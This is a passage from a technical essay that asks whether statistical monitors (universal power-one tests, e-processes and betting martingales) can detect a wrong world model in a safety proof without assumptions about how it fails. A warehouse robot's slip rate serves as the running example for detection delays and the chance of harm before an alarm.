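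Sepehri (2016), in *New Tests of Uniformity on the Compact Classical Groups*, found a similar gap between tests of random rotations. Some fast algorithms need uniformly random rotations in many dimensions. These are commonly generated by multiplying together many small random turns, but with too few turns the result is not uniform. Sepehri tested 51-dimensional rotations made from different numbers of turns, in samples of 200. Rayleigh's test, which averages the rotations and checks whether the average is suspiciously large, did not detect the non-uniformity after 200 turns, even when Sepehri pooled its results over 1,000 such samples (the p-value was 0.58). A test based on the eigenvalues of each rotation used evidence that averaging discards, and it decisively rejected uniformity from one sample of 200.

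Even the eigenvalue test found no fault after 300 turns. The best theoretical guarantee of near-uniformity requires on the order of 10,000 turns, with an unknown constant, so nobody knows whether the rotations were good enough after 300 turns or whether a third test would have found a fault.

### How long detection takes

With these exceptions removed, one assumption is left: the error shows before it hurts, in data that the monitor actually uses. "Before" needs a number, which the KL divergence supplies. For the robot with the new film, each lift contributes on average

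0.03 × ln(0.03/0.01) + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99) ≈ 0.0132

units of evidence against the model.

A monitor that is certain to alarm eventually in the real world, but has a probability of at most α of ever alarming under the model, needs at least ln(1/α) units on average by the time it alarms. Otherwise the model would give those alarms too high a probability. Dividing the evidence needed by the evidence per lift gives a lower bound on the average delay:

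expected number of lifts before the alarm ≥ ln(1/α) / KL.

This bound is the limit of Hoeffding's more general inequality as the allowed probability of never alarming goes to zero. For α at 0.1%, ln 1,000 is about 6.9, and 6.9/0.0132 gives about 525 lifts. By then the gripper has slipped about 16 times, compared with the five slips the model would predict.

A monitor can nearly achieve the bound by alarming as soon as the record of slips becomes 1,000 times as likely under a 3% slip rate as under 1%, which keeps its false-alarm rate within 0.1%. Each slip adds ln 3, or about 1.1, to the logarithm of this likelihood ratio, so the last slip usually carries it somewhat past the alarm threshold. This overshoot delays the alarm by at most about 83 lifts, and the rest of the calculation ignores it.

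Someone may be hurt before the monitor raises an alarm. Suppose that under the new film a box falls on someone in one lift out of 1,000, independently of the slips. The probability that this happens within the monitor's delay of 525 lifts is 1 − 0.999⁵²⁵, or about 41%. If the rate is one in 100,000 instead, the probability is about 0.5%. These figures treat the delay as exactly 525 lifts, but it varies from run to run. Allowing for this variation and the overshoot puts the 41% somewhere between 38% and 43%.

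Detection time falls quickly as the precursor's true frequency moves further from the predicted one. The following figures keep the model's slip rate at 1% and α at 0.1%, and assume, in the monitor's favor, that it knows the true rate it is looking for.

| True slip rate | Evidence per lift | Average lifts to alarm | Harmed first, if harm is 1 in 1,000 lifts | Harmed first, if harm is 1 in 100,000 lifts |
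|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0039 | 1,765 | 83% | 1.7% |
| 3% | 0.0132 | 525 | 41% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 0.0413 | 167 | 15% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 0.144 | 48 | 5% | 0.05% |

The detection delay depends on the logarithm of the false-alarm rate α, so even a large increase in α shortens it only moderately. Raising α fifty-fold, from 0.1% to 5%, cuts the average delay at a 3% slip rate from 525 lifts to about 228, and the share of runs in which harm comes before the alarm from 41% to about 20%.

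The designer also usually doesn't know the true slip rate. Suppose the designer uses the monitor built for 3%, but the new film raises slips from the 1% the model predicts to 1.5%. Each slip still adds 1.1 units of evidence, and each clean lift subtracts about 0.02. At 1.5%, the losses outweigh the gains on average, so the total drifts downwards and the monitor has less than a one in ten chance of ever raising an alarm. A monitor designed for 1.5% would eventually detect the change.

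How slips lead to harm matters as much as how often they happen. If the new film also wears out the gripper pads, and boxes start to fall only after 2,000 lifts, then a monitor that needs 525 lifts on average to raise the alarm will nearly always be in time. If instead one slip in thirty makes the box fall, the rate of harm is again one in 1,000 lifts, and about 41% of runs end in harm before the alarm.

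The robot observes the same 3% of slips whether boxes fall on people once in 1,000 lifts or once in 100,000, so the monitor alarms at the same time in both cases. The difference between a 41% miss rate and a 0.5% one comes entirely from how dangerous the new film is. The model does not describe a world with that film, and the engineer has to learn the danger from a source other than the monitor.

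## Do universal tests remove the assumption?

The designer of the monitor in the last calculation had to choose in advance the slip rate it would test for, which was 3%. Some tests need no such choice. They have power one against every law outside the model, meaning that whichever of those laws is true, they eventually raise an alarm with probability one. A defender of monitoring can therefore reply that nobody has to specify which alternatives the monitor covers, because it covers them all.

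### From one measurement to any model

Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins published tests of this kind in 1968. As Shekhar (2025) recounts in *Optimal Anytime-Valid Tests for Composite Nulls*, they adapted the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to data that arrive one observation at a time. Suppose a sensor measures the robot's grip force once per lift. After each lift, the monitor records the largest gap between the observed and the predicted cumulative frequencies. Chance produces some gap even if the model is right, so Darling and Robbins set a limit for each number of lifts that the gap would then be very unlikely to exceed, and kept the sum of the probabilities of exceeding these limits below α. The limit shrinks towards zero as the data accumulate. If the model is wrong, the observed frequencies approach the true ones, so the gap approaches a positive value and eventually exceeds the limit.

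*Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to A/B-testing and best-arm identification* (2019) gives a later version for a single predicted distribution, in which the permitted gap shrinks roughly like √(ln ln t / t) after t observations. According to *Betting on Bets* (2026), limits of this type are about as wide as Darling and Robbins's for records of moderate length and narrower for very long ones. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) notes that the 1968 tests applied only to real-valued observations.

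A world model is often a set of laws, and its observations may be images rather than single numbers. Ram and Ramdas (2026) extended the result to such cases in *Power-one sequential tests for P against Pᶜ*. They proved that if the null P is weakly compact, then for any false-alarm rate α a single test has power one against Pᶜ, the set of all laws outside P.

A set of laws must meet two conditions to be weakly compact. First, for any small share, such as 1%, one bounded region must hold all but that share of the probability under every law in the set. A model that allows a sensor an offset of any size fails this condition. Second, the set must contain its own limits. If laws in the set get closer and closer to some law, judged by averages of smooth, bounded functions of the readings, that law must also be in the set. For readings between 0 and 1, the set "mean at most 0.3" is weakly compact,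 but the set "mean less than 0.3" is not, because its members can approach a law whose mean is exactly 0.3. A model consisting of one law is always weakly compact.

Ram and Ramdas cover the complement of the null with small balls of similar laws. Each ball surrounds an alternative, and all its laws would yield evidence against every law in the null at some minimum rate r. If the null is true, the probability that the observed frequencies after n observations fall inside the ball is at most e^(−rn). Countably many balls are enough, so they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The designer gives ball j a share of the false-alarm rate, such as α/2ʲ, and lets it raise an alarm only after enough observations to keep its total false-alarm probability within that share. If the true law lies in ball j, the observed frequencies eventually enter the ball and stay there. Balls further down the list have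 smaller shares and need more observations before they can raise an alarm.

Weak compactness is sufficient but not necessary. In one of Ram and Ramdas's examples, the model has a sensor that reads exactly 0 half the time and 1/k otherwise, for some unknown whole number k. In reality the sensor always reads 0. The model is not weakly compact, because its laws approach "always 0" as k grows. But under the model, ten zeros in a row have a probability below 0.1% whatever k is, so a monitor can raise an alarm after ten readings. Ram and Ramdas also show that detection is impossible if the model contains laws whose KL divergence from the alternative is arbitrarily close to zero. No test then has power above α against that alternative.

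### The list of separating events

For independent observations, Ramdas found a necessary and sufficient condition for a test with power one against every alternative in a collection to exist. The condition is that there is a countable list of events, each about a finite number of observations, such that every alternative makes at least one of these events more probable than any law in the model does.

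For slips, the list needs only "a slip" and "no slip" on a single lift, because if the true rate is not 1%, one of them is more probable than under the model. For grip force, the list can contain "the force is at most q" and "the force is more than q" for every fraction q, since any two different distributions give at least one of these events different probabilities. Ramdas shows that if the model is a single law, events about single observations are enough whenever any list is.

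Some models can be tested only with events that involve more than one observation. Suppose a model says that a clamp always closes to the same width but does not say what that width is. No single reading counts against this model, but two different readings refute it, because every law in the model gives them a probability of zero.

For some collections no list exists, even though each alternative would be easy to detect alone. In one of Ramdas's examples, readings fall between 0 and 1, and the model allows any law that spreads at least 90% of its probability smoothly. The smooth part gives zero probability to any set of points with total length zero, while each alternative puts all of its probability on some such set. A designer who knew the set would need only three readings, because under the model the chance that all three fall in it is at most 0.1³, or 0.1%. But no single test has power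 one against all of these alternatives.

This obstacle matters little for digital sensors, which round their readings. Ramdas proves that when readings can take only countably many values, having a test for each alternative guarantees that a single test works for all of them. For independent data, then, the defender is nearly right that a test can eventually detect every false model.

A universal test has power one, but it may still raise the alarm only after harm has occurred. If injuries are the only evidence against the model, the test cannot warn of the first one.

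### What the mixture weight costs

Ramdas's proof constructs the test, which shows how long it takes. The proof starts from a separating event, such as "two or more slips in 100 lifts", that is far more probable with the new film than under the model. Ramdas turns this event into a bet with no expected profit under any law in the model. With the new film, repeating the bet on successive blocks of 100 lifts, with a small enough stake, makes the bettor's wealth grow exponentially in the long run.

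The designer does not know which event to bet on or how much to stake, so the construction divides a starting wealth of 1 among all combinations of event and stake. If the stakes are fractions, there are countably many combinations, so each can receive a positive share, called its mixture weight, with the weights adding up to at most 1. The monitor raises an alarm when the total wealth reaches 1/α. The total wealth is an e-process, which means that its expected value is at most 1 whenever the monitoring stops, under every law in the model. If it reached 1/α with a probability above α, its expected value on stopping at the alarm would exceed 1, so the false-alarm rate is at most α.

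The bettor's wealth is not well behaved partway through a block. Ramdas handles this by running n copies of each bet, where n is the block length, and starting each copy one observation after the previous one. At any moment, only the copy that has just finished a block counts.

Now take an alternative under which one of the bets has a positive average log gain g per block. Let w be the mixture weight of that bet and b its largest possible log gain from one block. Ramdas's bound is

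expected observations before the alarm ≤ (n/g) × [ln(1/α) + ln(1/w) + ln(2n) + b].

The term ln(1/α) already appeared in the lower bound on detection time. The term ln(1/w) is added because the alternative was not known in advance. The remaining terms account for the copies, the half of the wealth that the construction never bets, and the overshoot when the wealth jumps past 1/α.

For example, the warehouse robot might log about a million features of each lift, any of which could be the precursor. A designer with no idea which one to watch could give each a weight of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. The monitor then needs an extra 20 × ln 2, or 13.9, units of evidence. With the new film, a lift yields 0.0132 units, so this adds about 1,053 lifts to the 525 that a monitor aimed at a 3% slip rate would need, for a total of about 1,578. Adding Ramdas's reserve and overshoot terms raises the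 bound to about 1,714.

The following figures leave out those two small terms, keep α at 0.1%, and treat the delay as exactly equal to its average.

| Weight on the right bet | Extra lifts | Average lifts to alarm | Harmed first, if harm is 1 in 1,000 lifts | Harmed first, if harm is 1 in 100,000 lifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 525 | 41% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 350 | 875 | 58% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 700 | 1,225 | 71% | 1.2% |
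| 2⁻²⁰ | 1,053 | 1,578 | 79% | 1.6% |

Allowing for variation between runs lowers the 79% to between 76% and 78%. The universal test's extra delay matters little if harm is rare after the film changes, but if harm is common, it raises the share of runs in which someone is hurt before the alarm from two in five to almost four in five.

Not knowing the size of an error delays detection much less than not knowing where to look for it. For readings with finitely many possible values, Shekhar analyses a test that spreads its bets over all possible frequencies. By a standard approximation, a test that spread its bets over every slip rate from 0 to 100% would detect the 3% rate after roughly 760 lifts on average, about 235 more than a monitor that knew the rate.

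Ramdas and Shekhar both prove that some of their tests have the shortest possible expected delay, but only in the limit as α goes to zero. The delay added by a small weight doesn't depend on α, so it becomes a negligible share of the total in that limit. At α = 0.1%, a weight of 2⁻²⁰ accounts for two thirds of the delay, and α would have to fall to around 10⁻⁵⁴ for that share to drop to a tenth. The weights in Ramdas's proof of optimal growth are also far smaller than 2⁻²⁰. A bet on slips would get a weight of less than one in a billion even if it were first on the list, and if it were twentieth, the bound on the delay would be about 650,000 lifts. A designer can choose better weights, but only before seeing any data.

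The weights are also limited, because they cannot add up to more than 1. Suppose the robot's owner wants the average alarm to come within 1,000 lifts. In that time, a 3% slip rate yields about 13.2 units of evidence. Meeting the false-alarm rate takes 6.9 of these, which leaves about 6.3 to make up for the bet's small weight, so the weight must be at least one in 520. At most 520 unrelated errors of this size can have such a weight, out of the million the robot might encounter. A universal monitor still detects the others, but later. Choosing the 520 is much like choosing the covered set C, and the designer has to do it on the same kind of grounds.

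### Errors that shrink towards the model

The bound on expected detection time holds for each alternative separately but need not hold for all of them at once, as the clamp example shows. If the clamp closes to a different width on a fraction ε of lifts and to its usual width on the rest, the probability that two readings differ is 2ε(1 − ε), which shrinks to zero as ε does. A monitor that raises an alarm at the first difference has a false-alarm rate of zero and power one against every such clamp. It takes about 100 lifts on average to raise an alarm if ε is 1%, and about a million if ε is one in a million. No deadline works for every ε, and if closing to the different width makes the clamp drop the box, there is no evidence against the model before the accident.

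Ramdas's condition is necessary and sufficient for a single bound on the expected wait. The clamps fail it because no fixed number of observations separates them all from the model by a common margin. Assuming that ε is at least 1% would be enough to meet the condition.

Ramdas works through a similar case with measurements between 0 and 1, where the mean is at most m under the model. If the designer considers only alternatives whose mean is at least m + Δ, one bound on the wait for an alarm covers them all, and it grows in proportion to 1/Δ². Halving Δ therefore roughly quadruples the bound. Without a minimum Δ there is no common bound, because the true mean could exceed m by any amount, however small. To promise an alarm by a certain time, the designer has to assume that any error in the model is at least a certain size.

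### When the model fails partway through

The example so far assumes that the model was wrong about the film from the first lift. In practice, the supplier might change the film after months in which the model was right, and an ordinary test reacts slowly to such a change. With the old film, the bet on a 3% slip rate loses about 0.0092 units per lift, or about 92 units after 10,000 lifts. It then needs about 7,000 lifts with the new film to get back to its starting wealth.

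Ramdas's remedy is to start a fresh copy of every bet at every observation and add up their wealth. A copy that starts when the film changes carries no old losses. However, each new copy adds its starting wealth to the sum, so the detector no longer limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. The designer instead chooses a number γ. The average time to a false alarm is then at least γ, and the probability of a false alarm within the first n observations is at most n/γ. With γ at one million, that probability is at most 0.1% over 1,000 lifts, but for a robot that makes ten million lifts the bound exceeds 100% and is useless.

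In return, the detector bounds the expected delay after a change for the worst possible moment and the worst possible history. The bound has the same form as before, with ln γ in place of ln(1/α). Ramdas proves that such detection is possible for exactly the collections of alternatives that have tests with power one. In the robot example, γ is one million and half of the detector's capital drives a timer that keeps the average time to a false alarm below about two million lifts. If the rest is bet on a 3% slip rate, the bound is about 1,190 lifts. With a weight of 2⁻²⁰ on that bet, it is about 2,240. The actual delay may be shorter, but Ramdas also shows that no detector with the same false-alarm guarantee can average fewer than about 500 lifts. If the new film hurts someone once in 1,000 lifts, the chance that someone is hurt before the alarm is about 39% with a delay of 500 lifts and about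 70% with a delay of 1,190.

The limit on false alarms within n observations matters because a detector can have a long average time to a false alarm and still be likely to raise one early. In one of Ramdas's examples, each observation is an endless string of bits. Under the model, the bit in one unknown position is always 1 and the rest are fair coin flips. After a change, every bit is a fair coin flip. A detector can pick a position at random from the first observation and raise an alarm when that bit is 0, or at a very distant deadline if it never is. The detector rarely picks the constant bit, but when it does, the run lasts so long that the average time to a false alarm exceeds γ. The average delay in detecting a real change is at most two observations. But for most positions of the constant bit, the probability of a false alarm on the first observation is nearly one half.

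### Betting on every computable pattern

All of these theorems assume that observations are independent and identically distributed, either throughout or separately before and after a change. The world models Dalrymple and colleagues describe do not fit that assumption, because the next observation depends on the current state and the system's action. Ramdas leaves dependent data and controlled experiments as open problems.

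The assumption matters even for the slip counter. Suppose the gripper slips on exactly every hundredth lift. The slip rate is 1%, as the model predicts, so a bet on single lifts loses money in the long run at any stake. A monitor made of such bets has power one against every other slip rate in independent data, yet it may never detect this regular pattern. Bets on blocks of 100 lifts would detect it quickly, but the designer would have to think to include them.

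An older line of work avoids assuming independence. In 1966 the logician Per Martin-Löf defined a statistical test as a program that, for each level m, lists sequences to reject, with a total probability of at most 2⁻ᵐ under the model. The model can be any probability distribution that a program can compute, with any kind of dependence between observations. Since there are only countably many programs, Martin-Löf could combine all such tests into one universal test. If some test rejects a sequence at level m + c, the universal test rejects it at level m, where the constant c depends on that test but not on the data.

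The betting version of this idea is a monitor that combines every betting strategy whose wealth some program can approximate from below, a property known as semicomputability. It weights each strategy by 2 to the minus the length of its program in bits. If an alternative has a program L bits long, the combined wealth is at least about 2⁻ᴸ times the wealth of the best bet on that alternative. With evidence measured as the natural log of wealth, the monitor therefore loses at most about L × ln 2, or 0.69 for each bit in the description of the true world.

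For the gripper that slips on every hundredth lift, the pattern yields about 0.056 units per lift. If the program for that pattern is 50 bits long, the alarm comes after about 740 lifts. But a program's length depends on the programming language. Switching languages can add up to the length of a translator, and an extra 1,000 bits delays the alarm by about 12,400 lifts. There is no mathematical reason to prefer one language, so the choice of language plays the same role as the choice of weights.

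No program can calculate this combined wealth exactly. A program can only produce improving estimates from below, and it cannot compute how far off they are. A monitor could still raise an alarm when an estimate passes 1/α, which would keep the false-alarm rate at most α and eventually detect every alternative that the exact version detects. But no computable limit exists on how long the estimates take to get close to the exact value, so computing them adds a delay that nobody can bound in advance.

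Restricting the mixture to strategies that a program can calculate exactly does not help, because no program can decide in general which other programs do so. Any computable substitute also misses some errors. Suppose the model is a fair coin and the monitor follows a computable betting rule. A second program can work out the rule's next bet, output whichever side of the coin does not pay, and repeat this forever. The resulting sequence is completely determined, unlike the flips of a fair coin, but the monitor's wealth never rises above its starting value. A monitor on a real computer therefore has to limit its list of programs by length and running time, which leaves some errors permanently undetected.

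Even the uncomputable mixture has at most probability α of detecting a late deviation in time, so removing the cut-off would still not protect against one.

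## Do betting martingales remove the assumption?

The universal tests in Ramdas's proofs consist of bets, and the theorems about them require independent observations. Betting also has a simpler guarantee that holds even if each observation depends on earlier ones and on the robot's actions, and even if engineers change the monitor while the robot is working. But this guarantee only limits false alarms, which are alarms raised when the model is right. It therefore doesn't show that a monitor can detect a wrong model without assumptions about how the model could fail.

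### A bet against the model

*Testing by betting* (Shafer, 2021) treats the claim that a probability law P describes the world as an offer to sell any payoff for its expected value under P. A sceptic starts with $1, buys a payoff that can never be negative, and puts the proceeds into the next bet. The sceptic never borrows, so can lose at most the original $1. In Shafer's example, a weather forecaster decides each day what to forecast, perhaps rain one day and the temperature at 10 a.m. the next. Turning $1 into $1,000 over a year or two by betting against these forecasts would be convincing evidence against the forecaster.

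In the warehouse example, the model says that the gripper slips on 1% of lifts. Consider a bet that pays 3 for each unit staked if the gripper slips, and 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98, if it does not. Under the model, the expected payoff is

0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 0.03 + 0.97 = 1,

so a price of 1 is fair. If the bettor stakes everything on each lift, a slip triples the wealth and a clean lift reduces it by 2%. As before, the monitor raises an alarm at a wealth of 1/α, here 1,000.

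This wealth is a test martingale. It starts at 1 and is never negative, and if the model is right, the expected wealth after the next lift, given everything seen so far, equals the current wealth.

### Why false alarms are rare

Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, states that if the model is right, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The proof takes a few lines:

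- Choose any number of lifts n. Suppose the bettor stops at the alarm, or at lift n if there has been no alarm by then.
- Every bet is fair under the model, and stopping costs nothing, so the expected wealth at the stopping point is still 1.
- The wealth is never negative, and it is at least 1/α in every run with an alarm. Its expected value is therefore at least 1/α times the probability of an alarm by lift n.
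- So that probability is at most α. This is true for every n, so it is also true of the probability that an alarm ever comes.

The proof requires only that each bet is fair given the past and that the decision to stop depends only on the past. In a model, the slip rate can therefore depend on the box, the previous lift and the speed of the arm, as long as the model gives a probability for the next slip. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) also shows that one bettor can stop at any time and pass the accumulated wealth to another with a different strategy. An engineer who reads about an accident at another warehouse while the monitor is running can therefore start betting on a new precursor without increasing the false-alarm rate.

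The bettor must place each bet before seeing the lift and can count the wealth only when the bet is settled. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *The optimal betting wealth growth rate*, illustrate the second condition with a fair coin. A bettor with a wealth of 1 stakes it all on the third flip being heads, but the bet is settled only after the fourth flip. A bettor who sees the third flip could stop with a wealth of 1 if it is tails, or wait and collect 2 if it is heads. The average wealth is then 1.5, so the game is no longer fair. This is why Ramdas's universal test counts only the copy of a bet that has just finished its block.

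Ville's inequality applies only in worlds where the safety proof already bounds the probability of harm, so it puts no limit on the miss rate. A bettor who never bets satisfies the inequality, keeps a wealth of 1 and never raises an alarm. If the deviation comes late, the chance of a timely alarm is still at most α.

### Every bet implies an alternative

Shafer showed that a bet always corresponds to a rival description of the world. Take a payoff S with an expected value of 1 under P, and multiply the payoff for each outcome by the probability that P gives that outcome. The products are never negative and add up to 1, so they form a probability law, R. Dividing by P again gives

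S = R / P,

so the payoff is the likelihood ratio of R to P, and Shafer calls R the alternative implied by the bet. The slip bet above implies a 3% slip rate. Shafer notes that the bettor may have chosen the payoff on a whim, without believing in any alternative. The choice still determines which worlds make the bettor rich.

The same is true of monitors not designed as bets. Ramdas and Wang show that any test with a false-alarm rate of α is equivalent to an e-process, the generalisation of a test martingale to a set of laws, that equals 0 until the alarm and 1/α afterwards. For a single law and a false-alarm rate of exactly α, this amounts to one bet on the whole run. Its implied alternative is the model's own law, conditioned on the alarm going off. A designer who sets a threshold on a neural network's anomaly score implicitly chooses such an alternative.

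Shafer's approach also lets the designer check a bet before any data arrive. Each bet has an implied target, which is the wealth the bettor can hope for if the implied alternative is true. The 3% bet earns 0.0132 units of evidence per lift when the slip rate is 3%, so wealth after 100 lifts is typically e^1.32, or about 3.7. If the designer thinks a bad film could hurt someone within 100 lifts, this target shows that a monitor that waits for a wealth of 1,000 will usually be too late.

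### When the bet is tuned to the wrong error

Suppose the model is P, the bet implies R, and the true law is Q. The logarithm of the payoff can be split in two:

ln(R/P) = ln(Q/P) − ln(Q/R).

Averaging over the true law Q gives the growth rate of the bettor's log wealth:

average log gain per observation = KL(Q,P) − KL(Q,R).

KL(Q,P) is the evidence from the best possible bet, and KL(Q,R) is the evidence the bettor loses by betting on the wrong alternative. The growth rate is positive only if R is closer to the truth than P, as measured by KL divergence. *KellyBench* (2026), a benchmark for long-horizon decision making, states the same condition for gambling markets, where capital grows if the bettor's model is closer to the truth than the distribution implied by the odds.

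Suppose the new film in the warehouse raises the slip rate to 3%, and a box falls on someone in one of every 1,000 lifts. The table below shows how bets tuned to different slip rates perform. The figures for lifts to alarm leave out overshoot, as before, but the ranges in the last column account for it and for variation between runs.

| Slip rate implied by the bet | Average log gain per lift | Average lifts to alarm | Chance of harm before an alarm |
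|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0109 | 631 | 45–48% |
| 3% | 0.0132 | 525 | 38–43% |
| 5% | 0.0083 | 835 | 44–51% |
| 6% | 0.0035 | 1,984 | 53–61% |
| 8% | −0.0087 | no finite average | 72–81% |

For the 5% bet, KL(Q,P) is 0.0132 and KL(Q,R) is 0.0049, which leaves a growth rate of 0.0083 per lift, so the alarm takes about 835 lifts on average. The 8% bet loses wealth on average because its stakes are too high for a 3% slip rate, so it loses more on clean lifts than it gains on slips. It can still raise an alarm if several slips happen early, but the chance that it ever does is only between 34% and 44%. Ramdas and Wang prove that when the growth rate is negative, the probability that the wealth is above the threshold at lift t falls to zero as t increases.

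A bet tuned to 5% gains only if the true rate is above about 2.5%, and one tuned to 8% gains only if it is above 3.4%. Ramdas and Wang show that when measurements have normally distributed noise and the model predicts a mean of 0, a bet tuned to a mean of μ gains only if the true mean is more than μ/2.

They also simulated this kind of mistake with coins. Their test bets that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, against a model that says 50%. It rejects the model when the wealth reaches 20 and stops without rejecting it when the wealth falls to 0.05. When the coin really landed heads 60% of the time, the test rejected the model in 96% of runs, after an average of 139 flips. When the true rate was 55%, it rejected the model in about half the runs and took an average of 235 flips to reach a limit. The growth rate of the bet is almost zero at 55%, so the wealth was about equally likely to reach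 either limit.

It is safer to tune the bet to too small an error than to too large a one. If the true slip rate is 10%, a bet tuned to 3% raises an alarm after about 76 lifts, compared with 48 for a bet tuned correctly. If the true rate is 3%, a bet tuned to 10% loses money. So it makes sense to tune the bet to the smallest error that the designer needs to detect. Ram and Ramdas study the general problem of finding the bet with the best worst-case growth rate over a set of alternatives. When the sets of models and alternatives are both weakly compact (the condition introduced for universal tests) and some minimum KL divergence separates them, they show that one test martingale, or a slightly weaker process called a supermartingale, grows at a positive rate under every alternative.

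But the designer still has to choose that set. Even to follow the advice to aim low, the designer must know whether the precursor will rise or fall. If the new film is sticky, it might cut the slip rate to 0.5% and make boxes fall when the gripper tries to release them. A bet on more slips would then lose about 0.015 units per lift, while a bet on fewer would raise an alarm after about 4,500 lifts.

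### Bets that learn

The usual remedy is to adapt the bet to the data, either by dividing the starting wealth among many fixed bets, as the universal tests do, or by estimating the slip rate from the lifts so far and betting on that estimate. Until the gripper slips, the observed rate is zero, and a bet based on that rate loses everything on the first slip. A standard fix, the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule, adds half a slip and half a clean lift to the counts, so after k slips in n lifts, the next bet implies a slip rate of (k + ½)/(n + 1). This gives exactly the same wealth as dividing the starting wealth over all slip rates according to a particular curve.

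Shekhar's test uses this rule, whose first bet implies a slip rate of 50%. As a result, the learner's wealth falls to about 0.15 after 100 clean lifts, and the learner has to recover that loss before it can raise an alarm.

The learner's regret is the gap between its log wealth and that of the best constant bet chosen with hindsight. For the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule, the regret after n lifts is at most ½ ln n + 0.7, which is about 4.2 after 1,000 lifts and 7.6 after a million. This bound holds for any sequence of slips, so it requires no assumptions about the world, and it is the strongest reason to think betting avoids the relocation argument. If any constant slip rate explains the data much better than the model does, the learner will find it and lose only a little log wealth in doing so.

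Waudby-Smith and colleagues proved a general version of this idea in 2025, as Shekhar recounts. They consider an investor who divides money between two bets and adjusts the split over time. Under mild conditions on the payoffs, if the investor's regret per round shrinks to zero, the expected time to an alarm matches that of the best fixed split as α goes to zero.

Low regret only guarantees that a learner does nearly as well as the best bet in some class, and that class might contain no bet that makes money. Suppose the new film has tacky patches, so that a slip is followed by another slip 20% of the time, although the overall slip rate is still 1%. The best constant bet earns nothing in the long run, and the learner's wealth shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Someone who knew about the patches and raised the stake after each slip would get an alarm after about 1,540 lifts. A learner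 that keeps separate estimates for lifts after a slip and lifts after a clean one would take about 2,700, but its designer would have to think of separating the two cases.

A larger class covers more errors, but it also gives the bettor more to learn. Each extra slip rate lowers the logarithm of the bettor's wealth by roughly half the logarithm of the number of lifts used to estimate that rate. Suppose the warehouse handles 20 kinds of box in equal numbers, and the new film raises the slip rate from 1% to 3% on all of them. A monitor that learns one common rate detects this after about 760 lifts, as calculated earlier. A monitor that learns 20 separate rates needs about 4,200.

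If the film affects only one kind of box, the monitor with 20 separate rates takes about 136,000 lifts, because it also has to learn the 19 rates that have not changed. A designer who suspects that only one kind will be affected can divide the starting wealth among 20 bets, each of which learns the rate for one kind and ignores the rest. That monitor needs about 20,000 lifts. It is faster because its designer correctly guessed that the change would affect only one kind.

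Learning must also use only past observations. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) examines normalised maximum likelihood, the forecasting method with the lowest worst-case regret. Its probabilities depend on the total number of observations, so they generally do not define a sequence of fair bets, and the false-alarm bound can fail. Methods that predict each observation from the earlier ones keep the bound but have slightly more regret.

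### Widening the model slows detection

The model so far assumes a slip rate of exactly 1%. No real gripper will have exactly that rate, so a monitor that learns will eventually raise an alarm over a harmless error. If the true rate is 1.1%, the alarm takes about 263,000 lifts, or around nine months at 1,000 lifts a day. Ville's inequality does not limit the chance of this alarm, because the model is wrong. The alarm is still a nuisance, so the robot's owner would probably want a model that allows for small errors.

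The safety proof might instead cover every slip rate up to 2%, which makes the null a set of laws. Ram and Ramdas describe the bettor as playing a separate game against each law in the set, with only the smallest fortune counting. That smallest fortune is an e-process. Whichever law in the set is true, the fortune from the game against it is a test martingale, or grows no faster than one, and the e-process never exceeds that fortune. The e-process therefore has an expected value of at most 1 at any stopping time, and Ville's inequality still holds. Shekhar's test for sets of laws has this form. It divides the probability the learner gave the data by the highest probability any law in the model gives them.

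If the model allows slip rates up to 2%, the best bet on a 3% rate multiplies the bettor's money by 1.5 after a slip and by 0.97/0.98 after a clean lift. The bet is fair at 2% and unfavourable at any lower rate. If the true rate is 3%, the natural log of the bettor's money grows by only 0.0022 per lift on average, so the average time to an alarm rises from 525 lifts to about 3,120. If one lift in 1,000 hurts someone, the chance of an injury before the alarm rises from about 40% to about 90%. Enlarging the model therefore slows the detection of errors that remain outside it.

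The designer might also doubt the alternative. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (2024) allows both the model and the alternative to be wrong by a small amount ε, and shows that the growth rate approaches the ordinary KL rate as ε shrinks to zero. In the warehouse, even a small ε reduces the growth rate a lot. If the 1% and the 3% could each be off by half a percentage point, the monitor must distinguish 1.5% from 2.5%, which takes about 2,450 lifts.

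The best bet is harder to identify when the model is a set of laws. *The numeraire e-variable and reverse information projection* (2024) proves that for any set of laws and any single alternative, with no conditions on either, there is an essentially unique payoff with the highest expected log gain, called the numeraire. If the model is a single law P and the alternative Q gives no probability to events that P rules out, the numeraire is the likelihood ratio Q/P. The numeraire is optimal for an alternative that the designer has already supplied, so it cannot help the designer choose one.

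Ram and Ramdas extended this result to a continuing stream of independent observations. Earlier work had often taken the best possible growth rate to be the KL divergence from Q to the nearest law in the model. They proved that the rate can be lower, and can even be zero when that divergence is positive. The rate depends instead on the distance from Q to a larger set, the effective null. Some bets make no profit on average under any law in the model, and the effective null contains every law under which all of those bets still make no profit on average. A monitor cannot tell a law in the effective null from the model, even if that law is outside the model.

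Block length also matters. In the earlier clamp example, bets on single readings earn nothing, but bets on pairs succeed. Ram and Ramdas show that the best growth rate is the limit of what a bettor can earn on longer and longer blocks. They also prove that a test with power one against a given alternative exists exactly when some block length puts the alternative outside the effective null. This condition uses no outside assumptions, but a designer can check it only for a specified alternative. The older formula still gives the correct rate for weakly compact models.

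The effective null also helps explain why the bettor sometimes needs general e-processes. Clerico (2026), in *Sequential testing of conditionally constrained hypotheses*, shows that ordinary betting is enough for many models, namely those that restrict the average of some measured quantities given the past. An example is a model in which the chance of a slip is at most 2% on every lift, whatever happened on earlier lifts. Any e-process against such a model is at most as large as the wealth from a sequence of single-lift bets whose stakes depend only on earlier lifts. But if the model says only that the order of the observations does not matter, some e-processes have power and no single test martingale does. Clerico's theorem settles which form of bet to use, but the bettor must still choose the stakes, which determine the implied alternative.

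### Fast growth and timely alarms

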